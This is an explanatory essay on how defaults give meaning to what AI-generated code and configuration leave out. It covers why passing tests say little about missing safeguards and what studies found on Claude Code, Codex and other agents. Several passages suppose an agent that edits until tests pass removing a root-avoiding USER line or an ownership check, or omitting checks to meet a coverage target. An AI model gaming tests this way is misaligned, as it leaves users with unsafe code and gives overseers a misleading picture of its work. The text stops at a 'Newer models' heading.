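# Omissions that carry meaning by default in AI-generated artifacts

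## What happens when something is left out: defaults and the states they set

An artifact is anything an AI system produces that people then use, such as program code, a configuration file, a software repository or a report. No artifact specifies everything that matters about it. A program file may have no line about which account should run it, and a repository may have no statement about who may copy it. When an artifact gives no instruction, a default applies, which is a state set by a platform or a law, or assumed by a reader. A missing line therefore has an effect, often a specific one, whether or not anyone intended it.

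The effect follows a simple rule. Take one property of an artifact, such as the account a program runs under or the people who can read a file. If the artifact gives a value for that property, that value holds once the artifact is in use. If it gives none, the default holds. Either way, the result is the effective state:

effective state of p = the artifact's value for p, if it gives one; otherwise the default for p at that place and date

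The rule should include place and date because defaults differ between platforms and change over time. Two people can run identical files and get different effective states, and a reviewer who has only the file cannot work out either state.

A permissive default allows access or use unless the artifact forbids it, while a restrictive default blocks it unless the artifact grants it. If someone forgets to write a rule, access is therefore open under a permissive default and closed under a restrictive one.

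### A container that runs as root

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it partly isolated from the rest of the machine. To build one with Docker, a widely used tool, the maker lists the steps in a short text file called a Dockerfile. The file's optional USER instruction sets the account the program runs under. Linux identifies accounts by number, and number 0 is root, the administrator account with full privileges.

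Docker (2024), in a guide to the USER instruction, builds the same program twice. The first Dockerfile has no USER line. It starts from a standard copy of the Ubuntu operating system and runs one command, which prints the name and number of the current account. It builds and runs successfully, and the output is "User: root UID: 0 GID: 0". The second Dockerfile creates an account with the number 1234 and switches to it before running the same command, so the output shows that account instead. Both versions would pass a functional test, which checks whether the requested feature works.

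The person who starts the first container doesn't have to be an administrator, because Docker's engine runs with root permissions and a container built to run as root inherits them. An attacker who takes over the program in the first container has root access to everything allotted to that container, while an attacker in the second has only the limited permissions of account 1234, even after breaking out of the program.

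A careless USER line can also stop a working program, because an ordinary account may lack permission to open network ports below 1024 or to write to the folders the program uses. A person or AI agent who keeps changing a Dockerfile until the program runs therefore has a reason to drop the line and no immediate reason to put it back. According to Docker, most people name no user when they first start with the tool. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports at least one misconfiguration in 98.0% of the 52,895 images (packaged containers) with the widest reach on Docker's public registry. That figure covers all kinds of misconfiguration, so it does not give the share of images without a USER line. It also takes no account of who or what wrote each image, so it describes container practice in general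 rather than AI.

### A firewall that refuses by default

In AWS, Amazon's cloud computing platform, a virtual firewall called a "security group" sets rules for which network traffic may enter and leave a server. Incoming traffic is blocked unless a rule allows it, so if no rule allows SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server, nobody can log in that way. Someone who forgets the rule will probably find out within minutes, when their own login fails.

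The standard rule for outbound traffic, by contrast, allows everything, so a server still runs normally if its owner forgot to limit outgoing connections. Since the same firewall is restrictive by default for inbound traffic and permissive for outbound, it makes little sense to apply either label to a whole product rather than to one property at a time.

In *Protection of Computer Information* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that systems should deny access unless it is permitted, because the designers of a large system will always consider some objects inadequately. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to result in a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that excludes people tends to allow access and may "go unnoticed in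 normal use", since ordinary users seldom try the improper routes. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about errors in design and implementation, but their argument applies fairly easily to a missing line.

Refusing by default has two weaknesses. People notice a missing rule only when they try something it should have allowed, so a missing rule for a yearly task can go unnoticed for most of a year. The person who is refused may also fix the problem badly. AWS advises its customers to open the SSH port only to specific addresses, since a rule that covers all addresses lets anyone try to connect. A hurried user may fix a harmless omission by writing that harmful rule.

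### The same file in another place, or on another date

AWS's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, and in 2018 AWS added a further guard, Block Public Access, which rejects later attempts to open a bucket to the public. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, this guard was already the default for buckets that people created through the website, and in April 2023 it became the default for buckets created by programs as well. If a script with no public access settings created a bucket in March 2023, one later mistake could expose that bucket, but if the same script ran in May 2023, the guard would block that mistake.

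The effect of omitting the USER line from a Dockerfile also depends on the base image, the ready-made system on which the container is built. Docker's *Hardened, secure images* describes a set of base images that run under an ordinary account by default, so a Dockerfile that starts from one of them can omit the USER line and still avoid root.

OpenShift, a platform for running containers, departs from the simple rule. According to OpenShift's *Why do my applications run as a random user ID?*, the platform assigns each project its own range of account numbers and runs every container under one of them, even if the image specifies a different account. Images that need root may then fail to run. A missing USER line that causes no trouble on a developer's laptop can therefore produce a visible failure on OpenShift, so whether anyone notices the omission depends on the platform as much as on the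 file.

### Harmful gaps, harmless gaps, stated choices and bad settings

An omission is an error in which something required is missing, even if everything present is correct, whereas a commission is an error in which something present is wrong or harmful. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study from the compliance company Vanta, also uses this distinction to organise its findings. It scored code by three of Anthropic's Claude models against lists of expected safeguards, and its examples help separate four situations that are easy to confuse.

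Some gaps do no harm because the default already supplies what is missing. When asked for a tool that stores files in S3, two of the models wrote code that satisfied 7 of 15 items on the list, or 47%. The eight missing items included calls to turn on encryption and block public access. But AWS has encrypted new buckets by default since January 2023 and blocked public access to them by default since April 2023. Once the study credited both defaults, the same code scored 9 of 15, or 60%.

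The other six gaps had a real effect because no default filled them. The missing items included access logs, versioning (which keeps earlier copies of a file), and a rule that refuses unencrypted connections. How much such a gap matters still depends on use. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) describes a published research tool that inserts an address typed by its user into a system command without checking it. The missing check did no damage in the original experiment, where the user was trusted. If someone put the same code behind a public web service, a stranger could type commands instead of an address.

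Leaving something out can also be a sound decision, provided the maker states it. The Vanta study marked login services down for lacking certain protections on cookies, the small files a website stores in a browser. Two of the services set no cookies because they identified users by another method. The protections were arguably irrelevant, but neither model wrote that down. One sentence of explanation would have let a reviewer check the decision instead of guessing why the protections were missing. Docker similarly advises always including the USER line, if only to make clear who the container will run as.

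However, stating a gap does not make it safe. In another task from the same study, a model wrote database configuration that would leave the master password readable in a stored file. It noted the exposure in a comment but did not use the available method to avoid it.

A model can also write a bad setting explicitly. One model wrote a file-upload program containing "debug=True", which switches on a debugging tool in the web framework Flask. On a public server, that tool can let a stranger run any code they like. This is an error of commission, since a reviewer can point to the offending words. Leaving the setting out would have been correct, because Flask keeps the debugger off by default.

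The line between omission and commission is not always clear. The same upload program let anyone download any stored document because it never checked who was asking. The study classifies this as a commission, under insecure constructions. It seems more accurate to call it an omission under a permissive default, because each line does its job and the program serves documents to anyone by default unless someone writes a check. Studies that draw the line differently will report different numbers of omissions for the same code.

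### Platforms, law and readers

The defaults so far all come from software platforms, as does the one behind many exposed databases, where a table without an access rule may be open to anyone. Others come from law. Code published without a licence remains under its author's copyright, so other people can read it but generally have no permission to reuse it. This default is restrictive, like the firewall's, but no machine enforces it, and a person who copies the code sees no error message. Under a restrictive default, people notice a forgotten line quickly only when something blocks the use.

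Readers supply a third kind of default by inference. A doctor who finds no allergy mentioned in a clinical note may assume the patient has none. These defaults are the hardest to identify, because no manual lists them and two readers can infer different things from the same omission.

### What AI agents change

People forgot USER lines and access rules long before language models could write them. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by editing files and running commands, change who asks for the artifact and how closely anyone reads it.

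*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on "vibe coding", the practice of building software by describing it in ordinary language. It notes that people with little or no programming experience now build and publish complete applications through conversation alone. Someone who doesn't know that the platform requires an access rule is unlikely to ask for one. Even experts tend to describe what they want and leave out what it should exclude, a point that *VibeGuard* (2026) makes about software packages. In its example, one file turns on source maps, which can reveal a program's original code, a second lacks a list of the files to publish, and a third, which would name files to hold back, does not exist. The combination exposes the code, but an AI tool generates each file, or fails to, in isolation.

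The model's habits fill in what the person leaves unspecified. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) assumes that when the human supplies no security requirement, "the generator's default is what ships". The model's habits determine which lines the artifact contains, and the platform's defaults determine whatever those lines leave open. The habits partly reflect existing practice. Jha and colleagues report that generated Dockerfiles often reproduce patterns common in public repositories, such as running as root.

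Review could catch the result, but people review less of the work as agents become more autonomous. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy. At level 2, a person approves each set of code changes. At level 4, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits the work by itself, and the person approves only the outcome, which may be an application already running. Even people who see the code may not look for what is missing. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 developers work with AI assistants. One noticed at once that a generated function for updating profiles didn't check whose profile the user was changing. Another asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of a risk they had not considered. The other 12 either did no security review or expressed satisfaction with code that still had unaddressed vulnerabilities. Fourteen sessions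 cannot establish a rate for developers in general, but they suggest that casual review is unreliable.

Researchers study such omissions in several ways. In controlled experiments, they give models a task that mentions no safeguards, count what is missing, and sometimes repeat the task with a sentence asking for protection. Incident reports document actual exposures but do not show how frequent they are. Scans of deployed applications give a better indication of frequency and show the effective state directly, though an outsider cannot always tell which parts an AI system wrote. Audits of public repositories look for missing licences, notices and disclosures. Other experiments evaluate the checkers by removing a required item from a good artifact and seeing whether a test, a scanner or an AI reviewer detects the omission.

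## Why a check for wrong output can pass an artifact with something missing

Most software checks examine what a program does, as functional tests do, or what its source code contains, as static scanners do when they search for known bad patterns. If the fault is a missing line, the feature may still work and the scanner may have nothing to match. This problem arose in several fields long before AI agents wrote code, and each field explains a different part of it.

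### What a passed test is evidence of

Suppose a program should check that a user owns a document before sending it. How far should a passed test lower the suspicion that this check is missing? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the answer in odds:

odds of "missing" after a pass = odds of "missing" before × P(pass if missing) / P(pass if present)

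The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. When it is well below 1, a pass is reassuring. But if every test signs in as the document's owner, no test triggers a refusal, and programs pass equally often with or without the check. The ratio is then 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 generated programs lack the check and 600 have it, and 90% of each group pass the tests. The programs that pass then include 360 without the check and 540 with it, so the share without it is still 40%. Now suppose an added test, in which a second user asks for the first user's document, fails 95% of the programs that lack the check and none that have it. Only 18 programs without the check then pass every test, alongside the same 540 with it. The share drops to about 3%, which even a thousand more tests run as the owner would not have achieved.

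A ratio of exactly 1 is an idealisation, and the real ratio can be higher or lower. The table uses the same 1,000 programs throughout.

| Situation | Pass if missing | Pass if present | Likelihood ratio | Share missing among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test touches the check | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 40% |
| Better programs also tend to have the check | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 36% |
| The check sometimes breaks the feature | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 46% |
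| A test tries the forbidden request | 4.5% | 90% | 0.05 | 3% |

In the second row, the models that write working code are also somewhat more likely to include safeguards, so a pass is weak evidence that the check is there. The third row is more worrying because the programs that pass can lack the check more often than programs in general. If a small mistake in an ownership check locks out the owner, an agent that edits until the tests pass may remove the check, just as it may drop a troublesome USER line from a Dockerfile.

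Saltzer and Schroeder came close to this argument when they pointed out that normal use seldom exposes an unwanted route to data. Their remedy was to inspect protection mechanisms line by line, which is practical only if the design is small and simple. But an inspector can still miss an omission, because they read only what was written.

### Full coverage of incomplete code

Programmers often judge their tests by code coverage, commonly measured as the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Marick (1997) notes in *Classic Testing Mistakes* that coverage cannot show how well the tests would have exercised needed code that the programmer left out.

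Adding a missing check can lower a program's test coverage even though it makes the program safer. For example, a function might use four statements to find a document and send it. One test, in which the owner asks for the document, runs all four, so coverage is 100%. The missing check would add two statements, one that compares the user with the owner and one that refuses the request. The same test would run the comparison but not the refusal, so coverage would fall to five statements out of six, or 83%, until someone wrote a test for the refusal. Marick warns that people whose managers judge them on coverage tend to write whatever tests raise it fastest. An agent with a coverage target would have a similar incentive, and leaving out the check is one way to meet the target.

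Coverage can still help a person who uses it as a prompt for thought. In Marick's example, a tester sees that the tests have barely touched the error handling of a dialog box. The tester lists all the mistakes a user could make there, rather than working out how to trigger the unused lines, and may find that the program doesn't check for several of them. The discovery comes from the list, which the tester had to make without relying on the code.

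Cook (2010) quotes the software engineer Robert Glass, who attributes roughly 35% of software defects to missing logic paths and another 40% to unusual combinations of paths. Cook counts both as omissions, 75% in total, and reasons that on those figures even complete coverage could find only a quarter of a project's bugs. This seems too strong, because a combination of paths can fail even when every necessary line is there. Missing paths alone make up about a third of defects. A commenter under the post, apparently Marick, had surveyed many classifications of errors and thought 75% was on the high side, but said the share depends a good deal on context. All these figures concern code that people wrote.

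Cook also argues, independently of the percentages, that someone who did not think to write a piece of code is unlikely to think of a test for it. Another commenter objected that writing the tests first had helped him think about what could go wrong. Cook largely agreed, but replied that people who write tests afterwards tend to decide what to test by looking at the finished code. He suggests having different people write the code and the tests, whereas an AI agent that writes a program and then its tests does both jobs itself.

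A programming language can make some omissions visible. A third commenter compares opening a file in Erlang and in Python. In Erlang, the programmer writes out the possible results of an operation, so a reader who sees only "ok" can tell that its familiar counterpart, "error", is missing. The equivalent Python code opens the file and continues, and a reader sees no gap.

Better tests of existing code will not catch every kind of omission. In *Faults of Omission*, Marick (2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. If the design includes an ownership check and the programmer forgets it, comparing the code with the design will reveal the gap. If nobody required the check, the code, design and requirements can be consistent with one another and all lack it.

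### How the default changes what a test can reveal

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for refusing access by default can be restated in terms of likelihood ratios. If someone forgets the firewall rule that permits remote login, a test that logs in remotely will always fail, so the ratio is 0 and a pass proves that the rule is there. If someone forgets to limit outgoing connections, every ordinary test still passes, so the ratio is about 1. A restrictive default turns a missing permission into a broken feature, which functional tests are good at finding.

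The argument has limits, because Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation" but also count "unauthorized denial of use" among three kinds of security violation. They have an intruder in mind, but a doctor who cannot open a patient's record at night suffers much the same loss when the cause is a forgotten rule. They present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, which leaves room for such cases.

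Denying access by default also helps only when the missing setting controls access. The storage code in the Vanta study had no access logs or versioning, and leaving those out doesn't block anyone. A platform could refuse to create storage without logs and versioning, but it would have to decide that every user needs them.

### How a writer and a system can read the same silence differently

Logicians have studied what to conclude from a missing statement. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) gives an example database with four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four facts about who teaches whom. Two of the facts are that a teaches B and that b teaches B. Who does not teach B?

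Under the closed-world assumption, anything that does not follow from the database is false, so the answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown, so the answer is an empty list, because nothing in the database establishes that c does not teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would then have to add all eight negative facts to the four positive ones. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the two assumptions equally reasonable.

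Reiter says that the closed-world reading presumes total knowledge of the subject. An airline's database meets this condition because the airline lists every flight, so Reiter can safely infer from a missing entry that Air Canada flight 103 does not connect Vancouver with Toulouse. A configuration file that an agent wrote in response to a two-line request rarely meets the condition.

A person can leave a question open, but a platform has to grant or refuse each request it receives. If it makes the closed-world assumption, it treats any permission or prohibition that isn't listed as nonexistent. An empty list of permissions therefore keeps everyone out, while an empty list of prohibitions lets everyone in. Saltzer and Schroeder described this same choice between basing access on permission and basing it on exclusion.

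A developer who creates a database table without an access rule may assume that nobody has access, while the platform serves the table to anyone who requests it because no rule restricts access. Both interpretations of the missing rule are logical. A reviewer who has only the file should take the open-world view and treat access as unknown until someone looks up the platform's default.

The closed-world reading can even produce a contradiction. In Reiter's example, a database establishes that a property holds of a or of b, but not which. Neither claim follows separately, so the closed-world reading treats both as false, which contradicts the database. He proves that this cannot happen in Horn databases, which exclude such either-or statements. Software documents often contain them. If a design note says that "the gateway or the application" will check who is asking, a reader who finds no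 definite statement about either one should not conclude that neither does the check. The reader also should not assume, for either component, that the other one does it.

Reports from checkers have the same problem. If a scanner's report has no entry about access rules, the scanner may have examined them and found nothing wrong, or it may have no test for them. A reader who assumes the report is complete will conclude in both cases that the access rules are fine.

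### Penalty defaults

Scholars of law and economics also consider who has a reason to state what was left out. In *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, Boardman (2013) explains that courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts, and that a penalty default fills a gap in a way at least one party will dislike. This is meant to push the parties to reveal information by writing their own term. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989).

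Ayres and Gertner use the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) as an example. A mill had to send its broken shaft to engineers as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, so the mill stood idle for longer. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier could not have foreseen them from what it knew. Ayres and Gertner argue that this rule gives a customer with a lot at stake a reason to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

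Legal scholars disagree about whether penalty default rules exist. Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denies that contract law has any. In the same issue of the Florida State University Law Review (*Volume 33, Number 3*), Ayres defends the idea against Posner and against the economist Eric Maskin, whom he takes to be arguing that penalty defaults are inefficient. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow argue that parties can get stuck with a default they do not want because opting out has a cost. Bradley Karkkainen describes environmental rules that apply only if a company fails to make a satisfactory arrangement itself. The mechanism may therefore be useful even if Posner is right about contracts.

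A software default works as a penalty default only if the harm falls on someone who knows about the default and can change it. A blocked login meets this condition, since the person who forgot the rule is usually the one locked out. An open database table does not, because the harm falls on the people whose records are in it, who didn't write the code. Unlicensed code is a mixed case. Its default is restrictive but may not work as a penalty default, because the burden falls mostly on people who want to reuse the code, and the author may never hear from them.

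An AI agent can correct an omission only if the consequence reaches it while it is still working, for instance as an error message. An exposure that someone discovers a month later cannot change what the agent wrote. Platforms can change the consequences of an omission by changing their defaults, as the database service Supabase has done.

### The objection that absences are unlimited

A serious objection to all these arguments is that every artifact lacks indefinitely many things. A Dockerfile without a USER line also lacks thousands of valid settings that nobody needs. A checker can't report everything that is absent, so it needs a list of what should be there, and someone has to justify that list.

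The older texts support the objection. Even in Reiter's toy database, the negative facts outnumber the positive ones by two to one, and he expects a much larger gap in general. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. In their example, showing that a user named O'Hara has no way to reach file X means checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on.

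A written specification, the obvious source for a list, may be no more complete than the code. Bullseye, which sells a coverage tool, acknowledges in *Code Coverage Analysis* that tests based on a program's structure cannot find errors of omission. It adds that requirements specifications sometimes don't exist and are rarely complete.

Checks for wrong output also depend on judgement, since a scanner's list of bad patterns has gaps and doubtful entries. But a doubtful entry on that list causes false alarms only in artifacts that contain the pattern, while a doubtful entry on a list of required items causes one in every artifact that lacks the item, which could be nearly all of them. A researcher can therefore produce a high omission rate just by requiring too much. The storage code in the Vanta study, for instance, scored higher once the list accounted for what the platform already supplied.

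A reviewer can detect omissions despite this objection, because many requirements depend on something that is present. For example, a program that serves private documents needs to check who is asking. Such rules keep the list of requirements finite and give a reviewer something to look for, much as an Erlang programmer who sees "ok" thinks of "error". The rules still need a justification from a law, a platform's documentation, a published standard or the user's own request. An omission rate has no clear meaning without the list it is based on, and rates based on different lists are not comparable.

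Passing the tests is no evidence about an item they never check, even if nobody can agree on a complete list of what the artifact should contain.

### What the arguments predict

If the arguments are right, programs that pass functional tests should lack safeguards about as often as programs in general. The rate could be somewhat lower if models that are better at writing working code also include safeguards more often, and somewhat higher if safeguards cause some programs to fail the tests. Models could also get much better at writing working code while still omitting safeguards almost as often.

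Omissions should be rare in finished work when a restrictive default blocks the requested feature, because the feature visibly fails and the agent fixes it. They should be more common under permissive defaults, and for items such as logs and notices whose absence doesn't cause a failure. Naming a safeguard in the prompt should help with that safeguard more than with others. A general request to "be secure" should have a less predictable effect, because it leaves the model to work out which safeguards are needed.

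Checkers should find inserted errors more easily than deleted items, and a list of required items should narrow the difference. This prediction is most certain for functional tests and for scanners that only match bad patterns. It is much less certain for an AI judge, a language model that grades or reviews another model's output. The judge may have learned what a good Dockerfile or clinical note usually contains, and could apply that knowledge without a list. If AI judges noticed deletions as reliably as inserted errors when asked only whether anything was wrong, the case for giving them a list would be much weaker.

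## Experiments in which the prompt never mentions safeguards

To test what an agent leaves out by default, a researcher can describe an application's features without mentioning a particular protection, then check whether the finished program includes it. Such a prompt resembles ordinary use. The agent could ask whether to include the protection, but *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of how real users work with coding agents, reports that agents like Claude Code ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

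Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls a missing protection a capability failure if the model could not implement it, and a specification failure if the model did not infer that it was required. An experiment that uses only neutral prompts cannot distinguish the two, but one that also requests the protection gives some indication.

### Requested behaviour and unrequested hardening

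Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, ran such an experiment for the research firm Amplifying. They gave the same six prompts, one after another, to Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4). The prompts asked for user accounts, file uploads, search, administrator functions, an address where an outside service could deliver data, and a production configuration. Each agent built the application three times with FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three times with Next.js, a web framework for JavaScript or TypeScript, for a total of 12 sessions.

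Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests against the results. Of these, 25 checked requirements stated in the prompts. For example, a request without a login token had to fail, and the application had to reject a file named test.exe because the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files. The other eight checked for hardening, meaning protection that no prompt had requested.

| Unrequested protection | What it does | Claude Code | Codex |
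|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal prevention | Stops a crafted file name from reaching other folders | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| User enumeration prevention | Hides whether an email address has an account | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Negative page handling | Copes with a request for a negative page number | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Weak password rejection | Refuses the password "a" | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Login rate limiting | Slows or blocks rapid password guessing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
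| X-Content-Type-Options header | Stops browsers from guessing a file's type | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| X-Frame-Options header | Stops other sites from embedding the page | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Strict-Transport-Security header | Makes browsers insist on encrypted connections | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Seven of the eight tests gave the same result in all 12 sessions, which looks more like fixed habit than chance. The overall scores of 41.7% for Claude Code and 39.6% for Codex don't show this pattern. They also depend on how the list groups items. Counting the three headers as one item would raise the scores to about 56% and 53% without any change to the code.

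The perfect result for path traversal may be partly due to the prompt, which told the agents to put the job's ID in the name of each stored file. This makes a malicious file name less likely to do harm.

Passwords show how specific the habits are. No prompt said how to store them, yet all 12 sessions used a sound hashing method, which turns a password into a code that is hard to reverse. But nine of the 12 accepted "a" as a password. A minimum length check takes about one line of code, and each agent added one at least once, so its omission seems to be a specification failure.

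Stating a requirement did not guarantee that the agents met it. Claude Code passed 84.7% of the tests of stated requirements and Codex passed 83.3%. Both pass rates are about twice those for unrequested hardening, but the two sets of tests cover different protections, so the difference does not measure the effect of asking. On Next.js, the upload feature Claude Code built accepted .exe files in two of three sessions, although the prompt prohibited them.

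The study ran three sessions per combination, which is enough to identify consistent habits but not small differences between agents. Amplifying also has a commercial interest, because it offers companies similar analyses of how agents use their products. That business gives it less reason to want alarming results than a firm that sells security scanners would have.

### What the framework supplies

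The choice of framework affected the scores for stated requirements far more than the choice of agent did. On FastAPI, Claude Code scored 96% in every session and Codex 92%. On Next.js, Claude Code averaged 73% and Codex 75%, with individual sessions ranging from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati put the gap between frameworks at 23 points, which matches Claude Code's results, but the session scores give a gap of about 17 points for Codex.

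Six of the 25 tests were easier to pass on FastAPI because of its ready-made components. When Ong and Vikati removed those tests, the gap fell from 23 points to about 12, so the components account for roughly half of it. Ong and Vikati attribute the rest to agents writing weaker code without those components.

Some of this help is almost automatic. FastAPI uses a library called Pydantic, which rejects malformed data before it reaches the application's own code. Other help only saves the developer some work. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading data from another unless the other site's server permits it through a system called CORS. FastAPI has a component that handles these permissions in four lines, whereas Next.js developers have to write them by hand.

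The CORS failures complicate the argument that a restrictive default exposes omissions. In at least two of three sessions, Codex's Next.js applications mishandled the preliminary request that browsers send. This broke the requested feature, yet the agent finished without fixing it, perhaps because it never sent a request the way a browser would from the other site.

All six Next.js sessions failed the study's basic functional check, so some of the lower security scores may reflect programs that did not work properly. Since each prompt built on the last, an early fault could also spoil later tests. The six FastAPI sessions all passed the check, which makes them more reliable evidence. None of those six applications had login rate limiting, any of the three headers, or a check for weak passwords.

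A framework's default can also create a gap. FastAPI automatically publishes a description of every address in the application and the data each one accepts. The sixth prompt asked for a production configuration, but both agents left this description available to anyone. Codex also left up an interactive page for trying out requests. Ong and Vikati consider this exposure useful to an attacker exploring the application, but not a break-in by itself.

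A larger comparison by Tenzai, an AI security startup, shows a framework providing protection that the prompt didn't request. In December 2025, Tenzai had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) build the same three applications from identical prompts. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications. None contained an exploitable case of SQL injection, where text typed by a user runs as a database command, or of cross-site scripting, where such text runs as code in another visitor's browser.

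Tenzai's abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) explains why. The agents consistently used database queries that keep commands separate from data. They often did not clean user input at all to prevent cross-site scripting, but they used front-end frameworks properly, and those frameworks made the omission harmless. The same input could be dangerous if another program displayed it without that protection.

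### Protections that need a separate step

Tenzai had much worse results for protections that are not part of the usual way of writing a feature. Its abstract lists login rate limiting, security headers and protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which another website uses a visitor's logged-in browser to trigger an action. According to the abstract, the agents "didn't even try" to add such controls in almost all cases. Prakash's summary of the study, *Vibe Coding Security*, reports that none of the 15 applications had CSRF protection and none had security headers.

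CSRF mainly threatens applications whose logins rely on something the browser sends automatically, such as a cookie, so some of the 15 applications without CSRF protection may not have needed it. Rate limiting and security headers are useful in more applications.

The choice of agent made little difference. The blog xhack-net reports 13 vulnerabilities each for Cursor, Codex and Replit, 14 for Devin and 16 for Claude Code. With three applications per agent, those differences are too small to support a ranking. Tenzai researcher Ori David also told Holmes and McLaughlin that "we don't really have a winner" (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

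Tenzai combined three static scanners with attacks by Claude Code and by its own hacking agent. The study therefore also demonstrates Tenzai's product, although people verified every finding. The talk abstract gives a total of 70 vulnerabilities rather than 69.

An agent can also write a protection but fail to put it into effect. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes an experiment by DryRun Security with Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.2) and Google's Gemini (2.5 Pro). Each agent built a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game from product specifications that contained no security guidance. Every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware, which is meant to check requests before the application handles them, but no agent connected it to the application.

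A search of those files for rate limiting would find the code, but the code had no effect. Amplifying's test would count this as a failure, just as it would if the code were missing, because it sends 20 wrong passwords in quick succession and checks for a refusal. Testing the running program is therefore more reliable here than searching for the right words.

The game had a similar problem with logins. The agents correctly built a login check for ordinary web requests, but none of the three final versions applied it to WebSockets, connections that stay open so that players can exchange live data. Reviewers may find it harder to notice that a protection covers only some of the routes into a program than that it is missing altogether.

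DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes), or 87%. It also counted 143 issues across 38 scans, but some were probably counted more than once, because full scans at the end covered code that earlier scans had already examined. The six final scans found 53 issues. Some of these may predate the agents' work, since a scan of the web application found nine issues before development began, and Codex's final version had eight.

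DryRun found these issues with its own code review agent. TechIntelPro (2026) describes DryRun as a code security company, so DryRun benefits if coding agents appear to need close checking. The 87% figure depends on what DryRun's tool counts as a vulnerability, so it seems less reliable than the finding about the unconnected rate limiter, which anyone with the code can check.

In Amplifying's experiment, the static scanners reported nothing in any of the 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati say they ran five static analysis tools but name only four: Bandit and Semgrep, which look for suspicious code, and pip-audit and npm audit, which look for dependencies with known flaws. A missing rate limiter leaves little for either kind of tool to match.

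### Rules that the prompt left to common sense

Some omissions relate to what the application is for. Tenzai's prompts did not require shop orders to have a positive quantity, and four of the five agents allowed negative orders. Three allowed products with negative prices. In DryRun's racing game, the servers built by all three agents accepted scores and balances from the player's own machine without checking them, so a player could report inflated ones.

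Such omissions are harder to judge than a missing header. SecurityWeek acknowledges that the negative orders could count as a fault in the prompt, and a shop might use a negative quantity to record a return. Still, it is hard to imagine an online shop owner who wants to let customers place negative orders, and a human developer would probably block them or ask.

Tenzai also designed a test to elicit server-side request forgery vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make the application's server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. All five agents introduced the vulnerability.

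Access rules look more like a capability problem. The agents did reasonably well with simple rules about who may do what, but according to Tenzai's abstract, they struggled as the rules became more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". Listing more requirements may therefore help less with complicated permissions than with a missing header.

### Server configuration, and how people compare

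The same habits appear in code that sets up servers. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models one short request for an Ansible role, a reusable set of instructions for configuring a machine. The role had to install Tomcat, a server for Java web applications, and set up its Host Manager tool. The request mentioned no security measures.

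None of the 16 roles used Ansible Vault, which encrypts passwords and other secrets. Konala and colleagues report that the roles contained readable credentials instead, so the code included something unsafe as well as omitting a safeguard. Fifteen had no error handling, and six set no file permissions, so the server's defaults determine who can read the files.

The file permissions also allow a rough check on whether better code tends to be safer. Of the 16 roles, four of the six with syntax errors omitted the permissions, compared with two of the ten without syntax errors. Correct syntax was therefore a somewhat encouraging sign for file permissions, but not for Vault, which no role used. The sample is very small, with one attempt per model.

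Konala and colleagues also asked each model whether its code followed any standards. Seven models named relevant ones, such as Ansible's best practices, but their roles were on average no more secure than those of the six models that named none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group's average security score was 0.599 and the second group's was 0.618.

This study has a human comparison, which the studies by Amplifying, Tenzai and DryRun lack. Konala and colleagues also scored 119 Tomcat roles that people had published on Ansible Galaxy, a community site. They conclude that the models consistently did worse, and only one of the 16 models scored above the overall average for security. But the gap is modest, since the published scores imply an average of about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for people.

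Human-written roles also left out many security controls. Of the 119 examined, 113 lacked the configuration templates needed to apply a widely used set of Tomcat controls, and the best of the other six satisfied only 23.8% of that set. The comparison gives little reason to think that omission is unique to AI, at least for this kind of code. It does not cover professional teams' private code, which may be better.

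### Newer models

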